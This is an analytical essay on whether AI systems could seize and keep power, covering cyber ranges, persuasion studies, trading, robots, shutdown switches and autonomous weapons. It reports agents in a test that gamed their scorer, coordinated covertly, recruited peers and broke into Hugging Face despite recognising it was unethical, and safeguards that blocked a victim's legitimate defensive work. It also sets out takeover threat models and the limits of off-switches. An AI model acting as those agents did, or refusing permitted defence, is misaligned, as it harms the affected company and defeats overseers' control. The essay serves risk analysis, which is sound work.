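A weakness might disappear because general ability rises and improves everything, or because developers work on that weakness specifically. Epoch AI calls the first kind of world "deep" and the second "contingent". In a contingent world, developers would have to invest in each improvement separately. Benchmark scores could be almost the same in both worlds, because customers want models that can do many things and developers try to provide them.

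Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent view. Besides the general factor, its analysis showed a much smaller second pattern, in which models were good at long computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named this pattern "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models showed it most strongly. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, which did not automatically make its models exceptional at mathematics.

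In a contingent world, AI systems would mainly become good at what customers pay for. Although few customers will pay for skill at keeping control of a seized power station, many will pay for planning, persuasion and security testing, so AI systems could develop many of the abilities a takeover requires as a by-product of ordinary business.

Several weaknesses have disappeared quickly. Models with the most Claudiness were poor at advanced mathematics, yet the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came via Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well below the human average on the original ARC-AGI visual puzzles, while GPT-6.2 Astra gets perfect or near-perfect scores across the ARC-AGI series. Computer use was one of the worst areas in METR's 2025 comparison, but Browne, despite disliking Astra, describes its computer use as absurdly strong.

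Forecasting provides the best record, because Metaculus has repeated nearly the same comparison for two years. Wilson gives the professionals' average lead over the bot team in points per question.

| Period | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

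By the middle of 2025, the lead over AI had more than doubled in six months, but a year later it had almost vanished. Extrapolating from the 2025 figures would have led to the wrong prediction that AI would keep falling behind. Some of the movement is noise because the questions and competitors change each season, and the last small drop is not statistically significant. But the fall from 20 points to about one is much too large to dismiss as noise.

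AI progress surprised some forecasters. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. That was probably true then, but by August 2026 de Neufville thought AI was close to top human performance, partly because language models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics, which suggested they could produce new insights.

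Last year's gap is therefore only weak evidence that people will still be ahead next year. It is some evidence, since self-driving improved slowly for years and newer models have made no visible progress on TASTE. But the two rounds of TASTE were only about three months apart, whereas the forecasting gap took about a year to close. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with human researchers.

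The list of known weaknesses also depends on what researchers choose to test. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make AI look weaker than it is. But METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier for AI than real work, because they are usually cheap to run and score. METR also notes that the benchmarks it compared mostly leave out the main skills of management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. To stay in control of a country, an AI system would presumably need to be good at management or keep human managers.

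## Computer networks, persuasion and markets

Computer networks, conversations and markets consist mostly of information, so an AI system can act in them without a body. It can also work fast and run many copies of itself at once. These environments differ in how opponents can respond and in how clearly the system can tell whether its actions have worked. For example, a voter may politely agree with it and then vote the other way.

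### Breaking into a simulated company

To succeed against a computer network, an attacker has to get in and reach whatever is valuable. If its goal takes longer than a theft, the attacker also has to stay in the network while people try to remove it.

AISI reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations, which it calls cyber ranges. The hardest is Zero Energy, the network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into. Constantin reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find.

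| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve runs are a small sample. A model with a 78% success rate would still succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time. But GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and even a 78% success rate would be alarming at that price.

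The conditions favoured the models, because no staff were there to respond to alarms and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also warns that the results do not reflect public use, because AISI had disabled the safeguards that limit help with cyberattacks. This caveat matters less for takeover than for crime, since a model that escaped with a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would leave behind any filters that its developer runs separately.

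The absence of defending staff matters more. On Irregular's sets of smaller challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting software flaws. It scored 52% on avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The newer model had therefore become much better at breaking in but hardly any better at avoiding detection, which is the skill it would need most against alert defenders.

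### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit known flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. OpenAI had mistakenly included some impossible tasks. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for each other.

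About 1,200 agents eventually used this unsanctioned message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that Hugging Face's private data would help them fool it. OpenAI had never set up this check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed without attacking anyone.

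Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. By the time it cut off their access on July 13, they had found no general way to fool the scorer. The break-in succeeded without achieving its purpose, which fits the earlier suggestion that AI systems might become good at carrying out the steps of a plan while remaining bad at choosing one.

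Speed and numbers compensated for a lot of failure. Fortune (2026), in a July article on the attack, puts the total at about 17,600 actions, most of which went nowhere. Suppose that each action had only one chance in 5,000 of opening a useful path. The chance that at least one of them would succeed is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)¹⁷⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

A burglar who tried 17,600 doors would be caught long before the last one. Failed attempts to break into a computer network also leave evidence, but so much of it that people would struggle to read it in time.

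The incident is also the best evidence so far on Karnofsky's assumption that copies of AI systems would work together. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in it, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their tasks.

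Nobody had told the agents to cooperate, so coordination may need less explaining than Karnofsky's critics suppose. But the agents all came from one company, and many had the same problem to solve. They also got in each other's way and sometimes clashed. Around July 12 a large share of them stopped running, including all the main coordinators METR could identify, and the attack lost momentum. METR doesn't know why they stopped, but the agents could not keep themselves running on OpenAI's computers.

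### Defenders who have AI too

Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and work out what had happened. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), it first tried leading models, but their safeguards blocked work on malicious software. The company then used GLM, a family of models from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Safeguards meant to hinder attackers thus hindered the victim of an attack by the laboratory's own agents.

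GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it without the developer's permission. It scores 160 on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models score 171. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases the figure in its title on this comparison, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests. AISI had earlier estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open-weight model, was comparable to a closed model released five months before it. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the larger jumps that closed models made afterwards.

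A six-month delay can make a large difference in capability. GPT-5.6 Sol, still one of OpenAI's main models in July, never got through Zero Energy, but by December two newer models had done so every time. A defender who relied on an open-weight model might therefore face an attacker whose model was that much stronger. If the attacker had the older model instead, the defender would have time to find and fix flaws before the attacker could discover them.

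This time helps defenders only if they act. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon builds on a security researcher's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker loses little if its software crashes somebody else's server, but a hospital would need to be very sure of an AI system before letting it restart computers that patients depend on.

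Defenders can still achieve a lot. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to look for mistakes in the settings of a test version of its own research platform, and fixed several real ones. The team behind Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to the head of the NCSC, quoted in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

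Fixing most flaws may not be enough, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose that a network has 100 flaws, the defenders fix 95% of them, and an attacker then has an even chance of finding each one that remains. Each original flaw lets the attacker in with probability 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

If the defenders fix 99.9%, the chance falls to about 5%. This estimate is too high when both sides use similar models, because it treats the flaws as independent. Similar models will tend to find the same flaws, and a company can search its own new software before anyone else sees it.

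Old software is harder to protect. A fix does nothing until people install it, and in the meantime it shows attackers where the flaw was. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* found that an open-weight model could already exploit this delay in a popular web browser. In October 2026, so many critical flaws came to light that people began calling it "Black October". Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) interprets the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, since it meant that more people were trying to repair the internet.

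For several months the repairs seemed to be keeping up. In September the number of fixes was at a record, but attacks had not yet risen comparably. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, though none exploited new kinds of weakness. The attackers were using cheap models to exploit old mistakes faster, so organisations that had neglected basic security suffered most.

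AI systems therefore probably have a large advantage in this environment over people working without AI, who could not search as widely or react as quickly. Nobody has shown a comparable advantage over people who have similar AI. At Hugging Face the attackers got in, but defenders with a weaker model found and removed them within days. A system months ahead of every defender's AI might do much better, and it would also have more reason to stay hidden than the agents in July did.

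### Changing opinions

Persuading people can mean changing what they think or getting them to do something. Researchers have mostly measured opinions, which is much easier.

The largest experiment is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in 2025. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, then rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The most persuasive version moved people's ratings by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at first. In a follow-up a month later, 36% to 42% of the measured effect remained. If the 15.9-point effect faded at the same rate, it would shrink to about 6 points.

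Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of factual claims. Training a model specifically for persuasion increased its effect by up to 51%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points, so a hundredfold increase alone would add only about 3.2. This looks more like steady improvement than a route to irresistible persuasion, though better training methods could raise the effect faster.

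Hackenburg and colleagues did not compare the models with human persuaders, but Salvi and colleagues did in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which 900 Americans took part in short written debates. When GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it beat human debaters in 64.4% of the comparisons that had a winner. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage over people. Personal information helped less in Hackenburg's experiment. That experiment's sample was about 85 times larger, which is a good reason to trust the smaller effect, although the formats also differed.

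Elections are harder to influence than opinions on obscure issues. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for a presidential or party candidate. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points. The American effect was about four times the usual estimate for political advertising, but few of the likely Trump voters would have changed sides, because most began far from the middle of the scale.

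### Getting people to act

Some experiments measure persuasion by what people do. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human tried to steer their answers. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. People followed Claude's advice about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for human advice, even though following bad advice cost them money.

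In a 2024 study, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent a fraudulent email to each of 101 consenting volunteers and recorded who clicked on the link. The click rate was 54% for messages that an AI system had researched and written alone, 54% for messages by human experts, and 12% for ordinary junk mail. The AI system only equalled the experts, but it could write to a million people at little extra cost.

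Clicking on a link takes a second and seems to commit the person to nothing, whereas someone asked to hand over access to a data centre, or to ignore an order to switch one off, has time to think and colleagues who may object. No experiment has tested anything close to such a request, and ethics committees would presumably forbid most of the designs that could.

The scarce resource in mass persuasion may be people's attention. In an election with 10 million voters and a margin of one percentage point, a little over 50,000 people would have to switch sides to change the result. If one person in 25 switches after a ten-minute conversation, a campaign needs 1.25 million conversations. One copy of an AI system would need about 24 years of continuous talking to finish them, while a thousand copies could finish in nine days. But the campaign would first have to get 1.25 million of its opponent's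 supporters to talk to the AI.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of finding listeners at $48 to $74 for each voter a chatbot persuades, against about $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest, and Chen and colleagues judged that traditional methods were much easier to expand. An AI system that already talks to hundreds of millions of users would have far less trouble finding listeners, but it would risk discovery, since some users would compare what it had told them.

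A takeover might depend on persuading only a few people, such as the engineers who can authorise a transfer of money or open a locked system. Average persuasion effects across thousands of volunteers are a poor guide to whether an AI system could do this, because it could choose the most suggestible of these people and talk to that person for months.

AI systems can also persuade other AI systems. METR found that some agents acted as recruiters during the Hugging Face incident. They looked for agents that had little time left and pressed them to join experiments that would probably spoil those agents' own results, and in many cases they succeeded. When companies replace human staff with agents, a hostile system may therefore have fewer people to deceive, and the agents that replaced them may be easier to convince.

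None of these experiments gave the listener an AI assistant that could check claims or point out a trick, so they measure AI's advantage in persuasion only over unaided people. There is some reason to think that assistants would help. In an experiment with about 2,200 Americans, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 discuss a conspiracy theory with people who believed it. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. Rival sides that both used AI might therefore cancel out much of each other's effect, but not if people trusted the hostile system more than the one meant to protect them. All of these experiments also used models much weaker than those of late 2026.

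### Trading against other machines

Making money in a market means earning more than one spends, usually while competitors try to take the same customers or trades. Profits and losses give clear feedback, but they also depend a lot on luck.

In trading, a simple piece of arithmetic limits how far everyone can benefit from better tools. The economist William Sharpe pointed out in 1991 that, before costs, the traders who try to beat the market must together earn exactly what the market earns. Suppose the market rises 5%, and AI systems with a quarter of those traders' money earn 8%. Everyone else must then average 4%:

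(0.25 × 8%) + (0.75 × 4%) = 5%

If the other traders adopt equally good AI, they all go back to an average return of 5%. An AI system's trading profit therefore depends on having worse opponents.

Specialised machines overtook people at high-speed trading long ago. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill studied races on the London Stock Exchange in which several firms tried to make the same trade at once. A typical race lasted five to ten millionths of a second and yielded a tiny profit. All such races around the world were worth perhaps $5 billion a year, shared among the firms. A large language model takes far longer to produce a single word than a typical race lasts, so it would lose to much simpler programs, however intelligent it was.

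Slower trading gives a language model time to reason before each trade. In late 2025 the start-up Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six leading models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency contracts for about two and a half weeks. Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%, while the other four lost between roughly 30% and 63%. The contest had no comparison group of human traders. The models also traded with borrowed money in a volatile market, so results from a single contest reflect luck and risk-taking more than skill. AI's later success at forecasting suggests that newer models may trade better, but a correct forecast earns nothing if the price already reflects it.

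### Running a business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put models in charge of a simulated vending machine with $500 to spend. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218 in money and inventory, while one person who tried the task finished with $844. In its worst run, however, the model finished with $476. Models forgot orders or misread delivery dates, and some never recovered from mistakes that would be unlikely to stop a person from running a shop.

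Anthropic then let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claude found suppliers and took requests, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, and lost money. In a second phase, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit. But late in 2025, *Wall Street Journal* journalists testing a similar machine talked it into giving away its stock, including a games console, and it lost hundreds of dollars. A human shopkeeper would know that customers who ask for free goods usually don't have a good reason.

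These models are now old, and the sums were small. In a more recent test, from October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 ordinary office tasks from its own business, such as designing graphics, writing short reports and planning research. Each model got roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, but no model could reliably meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. The best models were good at programming and data analysis but weaker at deciding which experiment would be informative. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

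Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, gives a better human baseline. As in business, the effects of early mistakes show up much later, and players have to manage limited resources over a long run. In six months the best models went from hardly ever winning at the basic level to winning more than 90% of the time. At the hardest level, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% of games and GPT-6 Astra wins 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. Both results seem relevant to business, since they show that AI can improve very fast at this kind of planning, but that in October the best people were still far ahead when there was little room for error.

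The evidence does not show that AI systems have a general advantage in markets, even over unaided people, though they have an overwhelming advantage in speed and a growing one in routine computer work. Companies can buy the same advantages by using AI, and competition between them would pass much of the benefit on to customers through lower prices. But an AI system trying to earn money for servers would need only a modest income above its costs, as many ordinary businesses have. It wouldn't have to beat the market or drive anyone out of business.

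## Factories, energy supply and armed force

An AI system that earned enough money to rent servers would still need people to keep them running. Software can copy itself in minutes, but people do nearly all the work of making and repairing the turbines and transformers that supply the servers with electricity.

### Keeping a data centre running for a year

A data centre that uses one gigawatt of electricity needs about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. An efficient gas-fired power station supplying it would burn roughly 4 million cubic metres of gas a day. Crews must maintain the wells and pipelines, and engineers must overhaul the turbines every few years. Solar panels need no fuel, but someone must replace the batteries and electronics that wear out. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and American utilities have recently waited two years or more for one. Most data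 centres have diesel generators for emergencies, but usually store only enough fuel for a day or two.

Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat. Evaporating a kilogram of water carries away about 2.4 million joules, so a data centre that cooled itself entirely in this way would need

10⁹ ÷ (2.4 × 10⁶) ≈ 420 kilograms of water per second

or about 36,000 tonnes a day. Many data centres use much less, because they circulate water in a closed loop and blow air over radiators, though this takes more electricity. Pumps still wear out and filters still clog. If the cooling stopped completely, the chips would overheat and shut themselves down within minutes.

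The chips fail too. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,384 AI chips. Faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 of them. At that rate, the share of chips that develop a fault each year is

(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%

If every fault destroyed a chip and nobody replaced the broken ones, half the chips would have failed after a little over seven years. Chips would probably last longer than that, since a restart clears some faults. But one broken pump can stop thousands of chips at once, so a neglected data centre would probably stop working well before half its chips had failed.

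New chips are the hardest thing to supply. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the best AI chips. It prints the finest patterns with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, each with more than 100,000 parts. ASML buys the mirrors from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany, and those companies have their own suppliers. A chip factory also needs extremely pure silicon, specialised gases and staff who know how to adjust hundreds of steps when too many chips come out faulty.

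AI systems would be self-sufficient if they could maintain and replace their hardware without human labour. Doing most of the work would not be enough for long. Suppose that the whole chain depends on 20 kinds of work, and that AI systems have a 95% chance of being able to manage each kind alone. If those chances are independent, the chance that they can manage all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic, because a robot that could repair a pump could probably repair a fan as well. An AI system could also simplify the chain. It might run on older kinds of chip, which are slower but much easier to make, and it wouldn't need to supply eight billion people with phones and cars.

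An AI would not need to be self-sufficient when it took control. If it had working robots and a warehouse of spare parts, it might have years to become self-sufficient before the parts ran out.

### Robots in late 2026

Most of this work is manual, so robots are the most likely way for AI systems to do without people. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots took metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order needed on the line. One model tracked the job while another moved the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the trial lasted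 or how fast the line was moving.

If 96% is the success rate for a single bracket, the robots would fill a container of ten correctly only about two times in three (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). To fill 99% of containers correctly, they would have to place 99.9% of brackets correctly. A car factory also has many jobs besides sorting brackets, such as noticing when a whole batch is bent, raising the problem with the supplier, and repairing broken robots.

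Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks, but in simulation. General-purpose language models controlled a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

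GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. The laundry failures are a bad sign for maintenance work, because cables and hoses bend much as clothes do. Each attempt also started afresh, whereas damage that a robot does in a factory would carry over to its later work.

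Real robots show similar gaps. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the model before Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb, but only 36% at screwing one in and 32% at using a dustpan.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model in one test with real robots finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. Most of that money goes to failed attempts, since a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50. If a person paid $30 an hour could do the same task in ten minutes, the labor would cost $5.

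In an October test reported in 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading language models beat specialised robot programs at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised program at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until someone told it to hold the handles. When the testers removed the record of earlier actions, a model picked up blocks but then kept repeating the same failed attempt to put them down. *Robot-Use Agents* also identifies the delay between commands as a problem, but predicts that engineers will overcome it.

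Progress has been very fast, however. In mid-2026 Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, and did better when they supervised a separate program that already knew how to move. Playground tracks five sets of robot tasks and measures the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Playground calculates that the best model will finish nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks if the recent pace continues for another year, but only about a quarter at the average pace of the last two years. Three months is a short basis for a forecast, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that AI will struggle with a dishwasher for long.

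### How fast machines could build machines

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. They expect research to speed up enormously once the two totals are about equal, and industry to expand explosively after that.

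Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, set out how that expansion might happen:

1. AI systems direct human workers, for example by telling an untrained person through a headset how to repair a machine. This could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robots and more factories. With present physical technology, the whole system could double about once a year.
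3. Much smaller machines, perhaps as small as living cells, eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

A million robots that doubled in number every year would become a billion in ten years. If they doubled only every five years, this would take fifty years, so the argument depends heavily on the doubling time. It also depends on robots doing all the work. If robots did 90% of the work and people did the other 10%, the same number of people could produce at most ten times as much as before. Any further growth would require more workers or more automation.

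Mining and government restrictions are other bottlenecks. A new mine commonly takes more than ten years to open. Many robot bodies come from China, and The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. But industry can grow very fast when a government is determined. American factories made a few thousand aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944, partly by converting car plants. They had government support and millions of willing workers, which an AI system in hiding would not have.

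Estimates of when AI could be self-sufficient differ widely. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI becomes superhuman in late 2027 and by 2030 has a robot economy large enough to do without people. People in the scenario help build it because they think the AI is on their side. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is far more sceptical, and predicted in January 2026 that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. One reason he gives is that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and a robot that learns by watching videos gets none of this information.

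The argument about touch is now somewhat weaker. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges recalls assuming that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, after training on demonstrations, and the designer admits he "wildly underestimated" what was possible. Rebuilding a turbine is much harder than spreading peanut butter, though, and no published test covers anything close to the whole chain from mine to chip. The tests so far therefore can't confirm a date of 2030, but recent robot failures don't rule it out either.

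People may end AI systems' dependence on human labor without any takeover attempt. Companies already have good commercial reasons to automate repairs, mining and chip production, so an AI system that wanted control might do best to work honestly and wait.

### Switching the hardware off

Until then, whoever can switch off the computers has a large advantage. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that a central system can stop the model output of a job scheduled on its computers, such as a training run, within 35 seconds of an order to halt. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into AISI's hardest simulated network, so a 35-second switch could interrupt that kind of attack at almost any point.

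But somebody has to notice the attack and give the order. In July it was Hugging Face, the victim, that cut off access for OpenAI's agents, which suggests that noticing an attack can take much longer than halting it. The switch also covers only jobs that OpenAI's central system controls. It can't stop a stolen copy of a model on someone else's computer, an open-weight model or another company's agents. It also can't return stolen money or stop an ordinary program that an agent has left running elsewhere.

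Governments would need more drastic measures against AI copies in many countries. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, examined options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), including shutting down the internet and disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. He found that such measures would do great harm and might not work.

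Even a reliable off switch may go unused if shutting down the AI system would do too much harm. If hospitals, banks and power grids came to depend on the system, switching it off would hurt people immediately, while the danger from leaving it on might still be uncertain. Officials might then hesitate for days before ordering a shutdown, even if it takes only 35 seconds to carry out.

### Weapons and the people who control them

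Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Simple kinds are decades old. The American Phalanx gun, for example, can shoot down missiles automatically, because a ship's crew may react too slowly. In the war in Ukraine, some drones can follow a target by themselves over the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the link to the pilot, though a person has usually chosen the target by then.

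American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves each attack. The Science Diplomat (2026) reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that governments agreed in November to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines* (2026).

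Requiring a person's approval before a weapon fires does not guarantee much human control. In 2003 an American Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, after the Patriot system classified the jet as an enemy missile. The crew could have refused to fire, but they had little time and few other sources of information. An AI system that controlled what operators saw on their screens might be able to get them to fire without controlling the weapon itself.

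Autonomous weapons matter for takeover mainly because soldiers can refuse orders, and a coup fails if enough of them do. Weapons that need no soldiers remove this obstacle for anyone who controls their software, whether that is a general or an AI system. These weapons still need supplies. A small battery-powered drone may fly for only half an hour before it needs recharging. An AI system that seized thousands of drones could therefore do terrible damage in an afternoon, but to fight for a month it would need people or capable robots to resupply them.

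### RAND's three routes to extinction

In 2025 Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Vermeer explains their findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

- Nuclear war. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. Humans are too widely spread to target, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.
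- Pathogens. The team considered this a plausible extinction threat. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The main obstacle for an attacker would be communities that isolated themselves.
- Climate. Ordinary global warming would not be enough, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but AI would have to organise their production on an industrial scale and hide it from international monitors.

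Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction. An AI system would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to carry on without people. The last, which is close to self-sufficiency, is necessary because some people would survive the collapse of society, and the AI system would have to keep pursuing them without human technicians.

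The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about such risks, replies in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a very intelligent system need not limit itself to three methods that people already know. One reader complains that the reply doesn't describe a fourth. The complaint is fair, but RAND's arithmetic can rule out only the methods it covers. The arithmetic is most convincing about nuclear weapons, because their number and effects are fairly well known.

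### Ending human control and surviving afterwards

The Observatory's better objection is that an attacker can take control without killing everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01% of the population. That low death toll makes conquest look too easy, since a German army was already in the country. Germany also had its own farms, factories and police, and did not need Dutch help to survive.

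An AI system might be able to end human control but not survive afterwards, for example if it wrecked the power grid that its own servers relied on. Conversely, a network of automated mines and factories might need no human help but still be easy for an army to destroy. An AI system's needs depend on what it does with people.

| What happens to people | Must AI be self-sufficient? | Must people obey it? |
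|---|---|---|
| Their institutions collapse, and so does the AI system | No | No |
| They keep working for the AI system | Not at first | Yes |
| Machines replace them | Yes | No |

The option in the middle row does not require advanced robots, but it exposes the AI system to the sabotage and slow work that have troubled human occupiers. The AI system could use the time to have robots built, as long as the people building them did not realise what the robots were for or could not refuse.

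Because AI systems still depend on human labour, a system that wants to survive has a strong reason not to attack. A system that doesn't care about its survival lacks that reason, and one that badly overestimates what its robots can do might attack too early. Such indifference is plausible, since some agents in the Hugging Face attack sacrificed their own chances of passing the test to help the group.

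## Whether an advantage carries over from one environment to another

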